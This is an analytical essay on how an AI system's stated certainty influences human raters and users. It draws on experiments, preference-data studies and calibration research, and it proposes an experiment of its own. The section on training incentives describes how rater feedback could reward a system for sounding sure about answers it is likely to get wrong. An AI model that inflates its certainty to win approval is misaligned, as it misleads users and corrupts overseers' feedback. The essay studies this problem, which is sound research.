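If the company looks only at how many answers the rater accepts, it will notice when certainty acts as a cue but miss when it raises or lowers her scrutiny. Either change in scrutiny alters the number she accepts by only one, yet she judges 16 more answers correctly when certainty raises scrutiny than when it lowers it. Of the answers she accepts, 18 per cent are wrong at the start, compared with about 11 per cent when certainty raises scrutiny and about 24 per cent when it lowers it.

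With the cue, the rater judges 78 answers correctly instead of 74, but she is no better at telling right from wrong. She accepts more answers, both right and wrong, which helps when most answers are right. If only 30 of the 100 answers were right, the cue would lower the number she judged correctly from 66 to 62. Even in the original batch, she accepts 15 wrong answers with the cue and 12 without it.

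A favourable bias could give the same totals as the cue, and self-validation the same totals as added scrutiny, as in the experiment on comprehensive exams. When an answer is wrong, self-validation helps only if the rater's first impression of it is unfavourable. If she finds the answer plausible, the system's certainty will make her surer of her mistake.

### When certainty is a fair argument

In the example, every answer sounded sure, so the rater could learn nothing from how sure the system sounded. That becomes evidence when the system sounds sure more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose it sounds sure about 60 of the 100 answers and is right on 54 of them, and sounds unsure about the other 40 and is right on 16. If the rater checks as well as before, and her errors don't depend on how sure the system sounds, the answers divide as follows.

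| | System sure | System unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer passes her check | 45.6 answers, 95% right | 22.4 answers, 57% right |
| Answer fails her check | 14.4 answers, 75% right | 17.6 answers, 18% right |

She does best if she rejects only the answers in the bottom right cell. She then makes about 81 correct judgements, compared with 74 when she relied on her own checks. This means accepting answers that failed her check when the system was sure of them. With these numbers, the system's certainty is better evidence than her own checking, so she would be right to rely on it, even though an observer might think she was giving in to a cue.

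How closely real systems resemble this one has to be measured. One common measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer is stated with more certainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that stated certainty doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The invented system scores 0.79.

Some recent models do better than that on easy questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash for trivia answers with a numerical confidence. The AUROC was 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek, but these figures are rough because each model answered only 99 usable questions and made only eight or nine mistakes. When the researchers asked for confidence in the same answers again, using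 equivalent wording, between 4 and 9 per cent of the answers crossed an 80 per cent confidence threshold.

An AI's confidence ratings can separate right from wrong answers well and still be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on several kinds of question. The models' average confidence was 88 per cent, but they were right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

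Michael and colleagues had the models guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and state the probability that the guess was close. They varied only the difficulty, by changing how many years off a guess could be and still count as close. When the limit was one year, the models stated 34 per cent on average, while the true probability was about 10 per cent. When it was 20 years, they stated 81 per cent and the true figure was 92 per cent. The five models built to reason through a problem before answering did much better overall than the six ordinary chat models, whose average confidence was 66.5 per cent for a score of 52.8.

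This pattern is a problem for a rater who can't check the answer. Questions that are hard for the system are often hard for her too, so she has the most reason to rely on its certainty when that certainty is most inflated.

A more extreme example comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average stated chance was 62 per cent, but it solved nine, or about 10 per cent. It still tended to give higher chances to the problems it solved (AUROC 0.71). It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75 per cent chance, and 5 of the other 70. These forecasts are only indirect evidence about raters, because they concern the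 chance of solving a problem rather than confidence in a finished answer. But they suggest that a rater can learn something by comparing a system's certainty across answers, even when taking each number literally would badly mislead her.

Models also differ a great deal. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and measured their stated confidence with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25 per cent confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875. The models scored from 0.103 to 0.367, and five did worse than guessing would. Accuracy also affects the score, so the ranking doesn't measure calibration alone, but a rater who carried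 her trust from one model to another could be badly misled.

Most answers express certainty in words, and the evidence for words is weaker. When Tao and colleagues put short factual questions to GPT-5 without further instructions, the wording of its answers had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Asking it to hedge when uncertain raised this only to 0.53, while asking it to give its certainty as a number produced 0.72. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same request to hedge raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82. These models date from 2025, and the questions they answered were harder than Meyer and colleagues' trivia, so we can't tell from these studies whether newer models express certainty more accurately in words.

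Readers also differ in how they interpret expressions of uncertainty. According to Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people take "possible" to mean anything from a 17 to an 89 per cent chance. They also put the same trivia questions to commercial models under different role-playing instructions, such as answering as an employee trying to impress a boss. The models' expressions of certainty changed with the social setting, and how well their certainty matched their accuracy varied greatly. The calibration error reached 44 per cent in the worst case.

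A rater can therefore reasonably treat a numerical confidence as some evidence that an answer is correct, especially on the kinds of questions the system usually gets right. She has much less reason to treat ordinary phrases such as "it is clear that" as evidence, unless someone has measured how that system uses them.

### What training on each kind of judgement would teach

Suppose the company rewards the system whenever the rater accepts an answer. The 100-answer example shows how each role would change the system's incentives. The table gives how much the acceptance rate changes, in percentage points, compared with an answer that carries no sign of certainty.

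| Role of certainty | Gain from sounding sure when right | Gain from sounding sure when wrong | Gain from being right, if sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral cue | +10 | +10 | 40 |
| Raises scrutiny | +5 | −15 | 60 |
| Lowers scrutiny | −5 | +15 | 20 |

If certainty is a cue, sounding sure always raises the rating, so training would push the system to sound sure about everything. Being right still adds 40 points, as it does when the answer shows no sign of certainty. But accuracy is usually harder to improve than tone, and a system can gain the 10 points for sounding sure without getting any more answers right.

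If certainty raises scrutiny, the expected gain from sounding sure is 5*p* − 15(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the system is right. The gain is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. Training would then reward a system for sounding sure only above that level, which would make its certainty a useful signal to the rater. It would also reward accuracy more, since a sure answer gains 60 points from being right.

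If certainty lowers scrutiny, the signs reverse, and sounding sure helps the system when *p* is below 0.75. The system would gain most by sounding sure about the answers it was most likely to get wrong, and it would have half the original incentive to be right. In the 100-answer example, a company that tracked acceptance would have seen it rise from 68 to 69.

The last two lessons depend on the reward model learning that the value of certainty differs between right and wrong answers. If it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, it will learn only the average effect of certainty, which is one point in either direction, and will teach almost nothing about when to sound sure. The cue's 10 points are the same for right and wrong answers, so even a crude reward model can learn them. Training may therefore pass on the cue effect more readily than any effect on scrutiny, even if raters show both.

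If an answer's certainty biases how raters think, the system would learn much the same thing as when certainty acts as a cue, but mainly for answers that a careful rater can read in more than one way. It would learn to sound most certain about matters that raters can't easily settle. If certainty works through self-validation, raters would reward it whenever the answer makes a good first impression, whether or not the answer is right.

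When raters use certainty as an argument, training on their judgements can give poor results even if their reasoning is sound. The rater who accepts every sure answer is right to do so while 54 of 60 are correct. But her judgements reward the system for sounding sure, and once it sounds sure about all 100 answers, accepting them all gives her 70 correct judgements, fewer than the 74 she reached alone. By then, training has removed the link between certainty and correctness that justified her inference. Michael and colleagues raise a similar worry about training on human preferences, and Ulmer and colleagues cite work in which reward models gave lower scores to hedged statements. Those lower scores could arise whether certainty served as a cue or as an argument.

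A company that knows the right answers can avoid this problem by scoring the probability that the system states. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a system gets the best expected score by stating its actual probability of being right. If that probability is 0.7 and the system states *p*, its expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*². This is 0.30 if it states certainty, 0.25 if it states 0.5, and 0.21, the lowest possible penalty, if it states 0.7. Companies can't use this method for answers that nobody can check, which are the answers for which they depend most on raters' impressions.

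### An experiment that would separate the roles

An experimenter could take questions whose answers she has verified and write one right and one wrong answer to each. She would write each answer in a sure, a hedged, and a neutral version, changing only how certain it sounds. Comparing the other two with the neutral version would show whether sounding sure raises ratings or hedging lowers them, something the intonation experiments could not show. For each question, a rater would see only one version of one answer.

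The verification matters because, in a rating experiment, a correct answer labelled as wrong would look like a mistake that had fooled the rater. Meyer and colleagues found that automatic marking had counted several correct answers as wrong, and correcting these raised measured accuracy from 86 to 91 per cent for DeepSeek and from 88 to 92 per cent for Claude.

The experimenter would also vary the stakes at three levels, such as flat pay, a small bonus for accuracy, and a large bonus with a review of the rater's work. She needs three levels because certainty should change the amount of thinking mainly at the middle one. Varying the stakes is better than varying time because a rater with 15 seconds cannot look anything up, so certainty could not change how often raters do so.

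While the raters work, the experimenter would record their searches, the sources they open and the time they spend on each answer. These records would show much of the raters' scrutiny directly, whereas persuasion experiments infer it from attitudes and thought lists. Raters would also give a reason for each verdict and say how sure they are. Finally, the experimenter would tell half of the raters, truthfully, that she had assigned the signs of certainty at random. The table shows what each role implies.

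| Role of certainty | Checking, compared with neutral answers | Raters' reasons and confidence | Raters who know that certainty is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral cue | About the same | Reasons hardly change | Some effect may remain, mainly at low stakes |
| Argument | The same or less | Reasons mention the system's certainty | The effect disappears |
| Bias | About the same | Reasons read mixed evidence more favourably | The effect may remain |
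| Raises scrutiny | More | Raters name more real errors | The effect weakens if certainty had seemed informative |
| Lowers scrutiny | Less | Raters name fewer real errors | The effect weakens if certainty had seemed informative |
| Self-validation | About the same | Reasons stay the same, but raters are surer of them | The effect weakens |

To test self-validation, the experimenter could also show some raters the system's certainty only after they had checked the answer. This is easier than with an essay, because a line such as "confidence: 90 per cent" can appear separately from the text.

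The design has 18 combinations of certainty, correctness and stakes. The experimenter would need about 140 judgements in each combination, or roughly 2,500 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change in the 100-answer example, where the gap between right and wrong answers grows from 40 to 60 points. She would need about as many again for the raters who know that certainty is random, and more still because judgements by the same rater resemble one another. Detecting a change half as large would require four times as many judgements.

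Asking for reasons could change the verdicts, because a rater who must justify each one may check more. To test this, the experimenter could have another group of raters give verdicts without reasons. If they accept about the same shares of right and wrong answers as the first group, the reasons probably describe ordinary rating. If they accept more wrong answers, the raters in the main experiment were thinking harder than those whose judgements companies use.

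## Experiments on people who see an AI's stated certainty

Researchers in human-computer interaction have run several experiments in which people answer questions with an AI's help while the researchers vary how sure the AI sounds. Most of these researchers want to keep people from accepting wrong answers, and few set out to test the elaboration likelihood model. The participants are users rather than paid raters, but they make much the same decision about whether to accept an answer.

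Researchers usually know which answers are right, so they can compare agreement with right and wrong answers, much as persuasion researchers compare strong and weak arguments. Some also log whether people click links or search the web, which gives some indication of how much they think. An equal rise in agreement with right and wrong answers is consistent with stated certainty acting as a cue. Neither measure can show whether certainty biases people's thinking unless people also give their reasons.

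### Scores for an answer, its steps or its words

An AI's certainty may vary across the parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing this variation. The study recruited 192 Americans with university degrees and no medical job through Prolific, an online panel of paid participants. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Half of the model's answers were right.

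One group saw the answers alone. A second also saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split each answer into a main claim and the points for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw the answer's words shaded in red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. Everyone could follow links in the answer or use a search panel on the page, and the software logged both.

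Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent, while the other two displays did not significantly change it. The diagram reduced checking. Participants who saw it clicked a link on 31.8 per cent of questions and searched the web on 24.7 per cent, compared with 55.7 and 34.2 per cent for those who saw no scores. The table shows agreement separately for questions the AI got right and those it got wrong.

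| Display | Agreed when the AI was right (%) | Agreed when the AI was wrong (%) | Gap | Participants' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 82.7 | 51.7 | 31.0 | 65.7 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6 | 55.1 | 21.5 | 61.7 |
| Scores in a diagram of the reasoning | 82.0 | 51.9 | 30.1 | 64.6 |
| Shaded words | 88.6 | 57.3 | 31.3 | 64.8 |

The shading raised agreement by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, as expected of a cue. It is odd that marking uncertainty made people agree more. Perhaps the pale words made the rest of the answer look certain, or the shading looked like a sign of careful analysis. Other estimates in the same paper fit a cue less well, with agreement rising 6 points for right answers and 11 for wrong ones. The single score raised agreement when the AI was wrong and lowered it when the AI was right, which is closer to the pattern expected of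 reduced scrutiny. But none of the displays significantly changed the effect of correctness on agreement. Villavicencio and colleagues planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a change of this kind.

Participants who saw the diagram clicked and searched less, but the table gives little sign that they were less careful. They told right answers from wrong ones about as well as those who saw no scores, and the time they took did not differ significantly. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants could judge the answer from the diagram. One participant did not check because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". In the elaboration likelihood model, someone who studies the points for and against a claim is elaborating even if she never leaves the page, so clicks measure only part of her scrutiny. The diagram also changed more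 than the AI's stated certainty, since it laid out the reasoning too.

Participants who saw the diagram or the single score were less confident in their own final answers (3.96 and 4.09 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.25 without scores). Self-validation would require a change in their confidence in particular thoughts about the answer, which nobody measured.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Villavicencio and colleagues adapted most of their measures from an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024). *I'm Not Sure, But…* recruited 404 participants on Mechanical Turk and used answers that Microsoft's search assistant, Copilot in Bing, had given in July 2023. Participants answered eight medical questions and could consult any source. Half of the assistant's answers were right. One group saw the answers without hedges, and another did not see them at all. The other two groups saw hedges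 on half of the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and the other impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems like…").

The hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" that opened each answer, so a hedged answer was also less direct. Otherwise the content was identical.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 per cent and raised accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. People who never saw the AI's answers were the most accurate, at 74.2 per cent, which reflects how poor these answers were. The table gives the share of participants whose final answer matched the AI's. When the AI was wrong, this share is 100 minus the participants' accuracy.

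| Group | Matched the AI when it was right (%) | Matched the AI when it was wrong (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5 | 67.0 | 21.5 |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 90.2 | 52.2 | 38.0 |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 88.7 | 59.9 | 28.8 |
| Did not see the AI's answers | 77.9 | 35.3 | 42.6 |

With first-person hedges, people rejected many more wrong answers but no more right ones. A cue would have lowered agreement with both, so this looks like increased scrutiny. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group complicates this interpretation. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement by about 12 points for right answers and about 15 for wrong ones, close to what a cue would do. First-person hedges lowered it by about 4 points for right answers and 8 for wrong ones.

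The first-person group also accepted a smaller share of the wrong answers that carried no hedge, 56 per cent compared with 67 per cent in the group that saw no hedges. Regularly seeing hedges may make people more suspicious of everything a system tells them, or lead them to verify more answers. The difference between the groups may also be due to chance, and Kim and colleagues present the split between right and wrong answers as exploratory.

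The evidence on whether hedges lead people to check answers more is mixed. People who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web for 34.1 per cent of hedged answers and 23.0 per cent of unhedged ones. Those who saw impersonal hedges spent 2.23 minutes on hedged answers and 1.84 on unhedged ones. But with first-person hedges, logged clicks on the links in the answer fell from 14.3 to 9.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

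Participants may also have overstated how often they checked. In the raw data, they said they had based their answer on reading the links for 64 to 72 per cent of questions, but they had clicked a link for only 31 to 35 per cent. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the link. The figures for web searches come only from self-reports.

Kim and colleagues collected participants' reasons in free-text answers at the end. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system hedged because it could not answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Someone who rejects an answer for that reason is using the hedge as an argument. Another 13 wrote that the hedges led them to search for themselves, and 11 that they followed the links, so the hedges affected how much they thought. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was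 correct most of the time." That could describe a shortcut or a considered judgement. Certainty probably played different roles for different people, but the comments came after all eight questions, so they can't show which role it played in any particular answer.

### Relying on an answer without seeing it

Some experiments show people an AI's stated certainty without its answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 people fluent in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in each language, such as the capital of Kiribati. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

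In a separate test, Rathi and colleagues had three models released in 2024 answer multiple-choice exam questions and include a phrase expressing their level of certainty. They calculated "overreliance risk" by multiplying how often people relied on strongly worded replies by how often such replies were wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on sure wording (%) | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
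| GPT-4o's sure answers that were wrong (%) | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o (%) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | 25.2 | 34.2 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual people relied more on hedged replies in Japanese, apparently because hedging is so common in Japanese that they take it as less of a warning. Each person saw replies in both languages, so differences between Japanese speakers and other people can't explain the result.

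The risk figures are less certain than the reliance rates because they combine reliance on geography questions with errors on exam questions. Calling the result overreliance also assumes that people should have looked the answer up. In English, GPT-4o was right on almost 89 per cent of the exam questions it answered with confident wording. Relying on such an answer two thirds of the time is a mistake only if a wrong answer is much worse than having to search.

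An earlier study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), reports how often people relied on individual phrases. They never relied on "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", but relied on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68 per cent of the time and "I am certain it's" 96 per cent of the time. The rates are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little, such as that between "I am sure it's" (84 per cent) and "I'm sure it's" (88 per cent).

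Participants in Rathi and colleagues' task saw no reasons for the AI's answers, so they could not scrutinise reasons or interpret them favourably. Certainty could act only as a cue or an argument, or by making people feel that looking something up was unnecessary. The task can't separate these possibilities, because relying on the AI and declining to check are the same response. The results suggest that hedges matter more than assurances. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely even more on plain replies, such as "The answer is…", than on strongly worded ones. If so, adding "I am certain" to a plain answer does not make people rely on it more, whereas adding "maybe" makes them rely on it much less.

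### Certainty that tracks accuracy

Kim and colleagues hedged half of the answers regardless of whether they were right, so the AI's stated certainty could not help people judge which answers to trust. Real systems could make stated certainty more informative. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence. People's confidence in the answers then came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

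As in the 100-answer example, people can improve in this way without thinking harder, just by following certainty that tracks accuracy, whether they use it as a cue or as an argument.

UC Irvine (2025), in its account of the same work, reports that people generally overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers better. Length may have served as a cue for people who could not judge the explanations.

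*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedging separately from detail. Its 210 participants read a conversation in which a "helper" told a "worker" where to place puzzle pieces, then judged the worker's latest move. Participants accepted 78.3 per cent of wrong moves when the worker sent a generic message, 57.1 per cent when it described the move, and 36.4 per cent when it hedged. Those who could see the board accepted 30.1 per cent.

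Describing the move lowered acceptance without making the worker seem less confident, presumably because it gave people something to check. Detail alone could therefore explain about half of the drop between the generic and the hedged messages. Hedging also helped people tell right moves from wrong ones, which a plain cue would not do. The hedges might have prompted closer reading, or they might have come more often with wrong moves and so served as evidence. An exploratory group of 42 people saw hedges triggered by a measure of the system's uncertainty. They accepted 50.2 per cent of wrong moves, and the hedges did not help them tell right moves from wrong ones in the same way.

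### The appeal of moderate certainty

People don't always trust an AI more when it expresses more certainty. Xu, Song and Lee (2025), in *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with advice from a language model that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. According to a co-author's summary, medium uncertainty produced the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the advice was accurate.

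If players had simply used the adviser's certainty as a cue to trust its advice, they would have trusted the surest adviser most. The peak at medium certainty fits better with players judging whether the stated certainty was plausible. An adviser who is always sure in a guessing game looks careless, as reflective thinkers seemed to conclude about forecasters in Palmeira and Heath's study. But people can also make this inference quickly and use it as a cue, and the study couldn't measure whether players checked the advice because Codenames gives them nothing to look up. Performance improved even when the advice was poor, so medium certainty may have left players freer to use their own ideas. Testing that would require knowing what they would have guessed before they saw the advice.

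### Different stakes, and learning the truth

The largest experiment on this subject also comes closest to varying the stakes. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people an AI's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, another kind of confidence or source indicator, or no indicator. Participants rated its accuracy and how much they trusted the chatbot, then learned whether it was right and rated it again.

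The indicators had a small effect on the first ratings and none once people knew the truth. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator accompanied them. The sixth postulate would predict this if confidence were a cue and people thought harder about medical answers. But medical and gardening questions differ in other ways too. People may know less about medicine, or may already believe that chatbots give bad medical advice. A cleaner test would keep the question the same and change only what is at stake. The experiment also can't show how many people would have checked the answer, because it measured perceptions.

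The second set of ratings contrasts with the witness experiments, in which a sure witness lost more credibility than an unsure one after a mistake. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who expected to react to an AI in the same way. One said of a confident wrong answer, "I would probably not use AI again." The experiment suggests that people overestimate how much a confident mistake would bother them. However, participants learned about only one answer, and a single error is little evidence of whether a system's certainty is generally reliable.

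Interviewees also understood an "85 per cent" label in different ways. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. Several switched between meanings within a single interview. One participant believed that a confident system had already verified its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Another would use the label to decide how much research to do.

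Both would check a confident answer less, as participants in Sah and colleagues' experiment did when they had to pay for an adviser's record. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from eight interviews. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that most verify answers at least sometimes, mainly by looking elsewhere and inspecting sources rather than by relying on the AI's stated confidence.

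### Where people look in a long answer

The experiments so far mostly used short answers or asked for a single verdict. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, so uncertainty marks can change which parts people scrutinise as well as how much they scrutinise overall. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, tested a tool that picks out doubtful claims, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people each used the tool and a simpler display that marked uncertain sentences, and could save up to five checks with each.

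With U-Lens, people took an average of 159 seconds from starting a check to saving it, compared with 211 seconds with the simpler marks. They also made fewer checks on claims that had nothing wrong with them. They used the tool's main recommended action in only 43 of the 90 checks, so they were not simply following it.

But six participants worried about fragmented reading or losing overall understanding. One admitted, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". Another thought there was "no way" to catch a mistake in a sentence the tool had not marked. In the elaboration likelihood model's terms, the tool may have raised scrutiny of the marked claims and lowered it for the rest. If so, an experimenter who averaged over the whole answer could find no change. To detect both effects, she would need to plant errors in marked and unmarked sentences and compare how many of each people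 catch.

The interviews also come closer than the clicks to showing bias. Nine of the 18 participants said that the explanations changed or increased their suspicion of a claim. Someone who reads a sentence looking for the fault a tool has described is biased towards finding one. This bias would be harmful if it led her to reject accurate claims, but Mei and colleagues found no sign of that in the number of wasted checks. The sample was small and the tool gave explanations as well as marks, so the study can't attribute the change to stated certainty alone.

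An experiment on clarifying questions, rather than certainty, shows how to measure scrutiny of a longer answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to use an AI for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Each person made three decisions, and two of the AI's three recommendations each broke a requirement the person had been given. For half of the participants, the AI first asked two questions about their preferences. These people spent less time reviewing the recommendations, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including those that broke a requirement. They were also less likely to catch an error in a part of the decision that the AI had asked about, although their general trust in the AI was no higher.

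Zheng and colleagues chose this kind of error after a pilot with 21 people, in which six noticed a broken requirement but only one noticed a false fact. If hardly anyone can find the errors, an experiment on certainty will detect no change in scrutiny even if people read more closely. Records of ordinary conversations can't replace planted errors because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

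### Studies that use the model to explain AI persuasion

Several recent studies of AI persuasion cite the elaboration likelihood model, though mostly after collecting their data. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) compared the techniques that language models and people use to persuade. The models relied mostly on logic, evidence and structured reasoning, which the paper maps onto the central route. People relied more on emotion, testimony and social pressure, which it maps onto the peripheral route.

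This describes the messages but not how anyone processed them. A well-structured list of evidence can still persuade by the peripheral route if its length impresses the reader. An AI that supplies many reasons in a confident tone might persuade hurried people largely through cues.

*The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026) found that AI-generated information could be as useful as information written by people, whatever the user's knowledge of the subject. Knowledge is one of the model's conditions for careful thinking, so users who knew more may still have processed the information by a different route from those who knew less. Testing this would require strong and weak versions of the content.

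*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests that people may out-persuade o3, an OpenAI model, when their audience is thinking carefully, because people can tailor arguments to a particular listener. It leaves this to a future experiment that would manipulate whether the audience takes the central or the peripheral route. The certainty experiments did not manipulate the route either. Kim and colleagues, for example, paid every participant a flat $5. They could have tested whether hedges mattered less to people with more reason to check by promising half of the participants a bonus for each correct answer.

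## What ratings and preference data show about certainty

A paid rater who accepts a wrong answer can affect how the system answers everyone, whereas a user who accepts one usually affects only her own decision. Training usually uses raters' judgements after the system has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one. The record contains only the two answers and her choice, not her reasons, so it is the same whether she looked up a fact or went by the tone.

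### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came close to running a persuasion experiment on raters. Five language models wrote product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. In some conditions, a hidden instruction told the model to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions varied how complex the language was, and a baseline condition had none of these instructions.

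Three groups of crowdworkers judged the 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers each found factual errors and misstatements of the prompt. It leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

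| Tone the model was told to use | Factual errors, crowdworkers (%) | Factual errors, researchers (%) | Misstated prompt, crowdworkers (%) | Misstated prompt, researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Crowdworkers marked fewer errors in more assertive answers, while the researchers found more. The crowdworkers marked factual errors at a little over half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones.

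The researchers' figures are rough because they come from small samples. Their percentages match 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the apparent doubling of the error rate from cautious to assertive answers could be chance. In assertive answers, however, the gap between the errors the crowdworkers marked and the errors the researchers found is too large to be chance. If the answers the researchers checked were typical, the crowdworkers missed about nine in ten of the factual errors in assertive answers, even if every mark they made was correct.

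These totals can't show which role the tone played. If it made the workers check less carefully, they should have missed more real errors without marking fewer correct answers by mistake. If it was a cue to accept, they should have marked fewer real errors and fewer correct answers. Telling these apart would require comparing each worker's marks with the researchers' verdict on the same answer.

The workers probably weren't thinking very hard in any condition. Their instructions were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and Hosking and colleagues put median pay at over £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error and scoring their quality, which left little time to look anything up.

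Another of their experiments suggests that workers' general impressions of an answer affected their specific judgements. The researchers included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make an answer less true. Workers who think an answer is bad may expect errors in it, which would be a bias, or may mark errors without looking for them.

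The questions a company asks its raters also affect their ratings. Workers who checked answers for errors before scoring quality gave scores that reflected those errors more closely than did the scores of workers asked only about quality. Raters who must give reasons may therefore rate differently from raters who give only a verdict, though some of the workers may have wanted their scores to agree with the errors they had marked.

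The quality scores correlated at 0.68 with the third group's ratings of assertiveness. The group was asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good answer is usually persuasive, so some of the correlation comes from the wording of the question. This makes it weaker evidence that raters reward certainty. Hosking and colleagues also point out that they can't tell whether assertiveness raises quality ratings or good answers come across as assertive.

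### Hedges in preference data

*Relying on the Unreliable* looks for the same tendency in training data by searching four preference datasets for phrases expressing certainty or doubt. Phrases expressing certainty appeared in 2.72 per cent of chosen texts and 2.95 per cent of rejected ones. Hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of chosen texts and 5.02 per cent of rejected ones. Since each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, texts with hedges were chosen about 47 per cent of the time, and texts expressing certainty about 48 per cent.

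Within pairs, raters liked plain texts best, choosing them 9 per cent more often than texts that expressed certainty. They slightly disfavoured hedged texts, choosing them 9 per cent less often than plain texts and 8 per cent less often than texts that expressed certainty. Similarly, users rely on plain replies at least as readily as on replies that express certainty.

The four datasets support only the claim that raters tend to pass over hedged answers, and they don't show that those answers were accurate. Later writers often make a stronger claim. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, holds that comparing answers in pairs tends to favour assertive ones. *The Polite Liar* (2025) claims that raters often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over a hedged answer that is accurate.

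The main problem with this kind of evidence is that hedges aren't randomly assigned, and AI systems hedge more when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 per cent. If a rater compares one answer of each kind and their errors are independent, only the unhedged answer is right in 38 per cent of pairs, and only the hedged answer is right in 14 per cent. A rater who always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, and otherwise chooses at random, would therefore choose the unhedged answer 62 per cent of the time, even though hedging itself has no effect on her choice.

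A rater who pays no attention to wording would therefore produce a 24-point gap. If the rater noticed the difference in correctness only half the time, the gap would still be 12 points. The older datasets came from different systems, and many of the texts were summaries, so this does not prove that correctness explains the raters' choices there. But a preference as large as the one in those datasets could arise without any bias against hedging.

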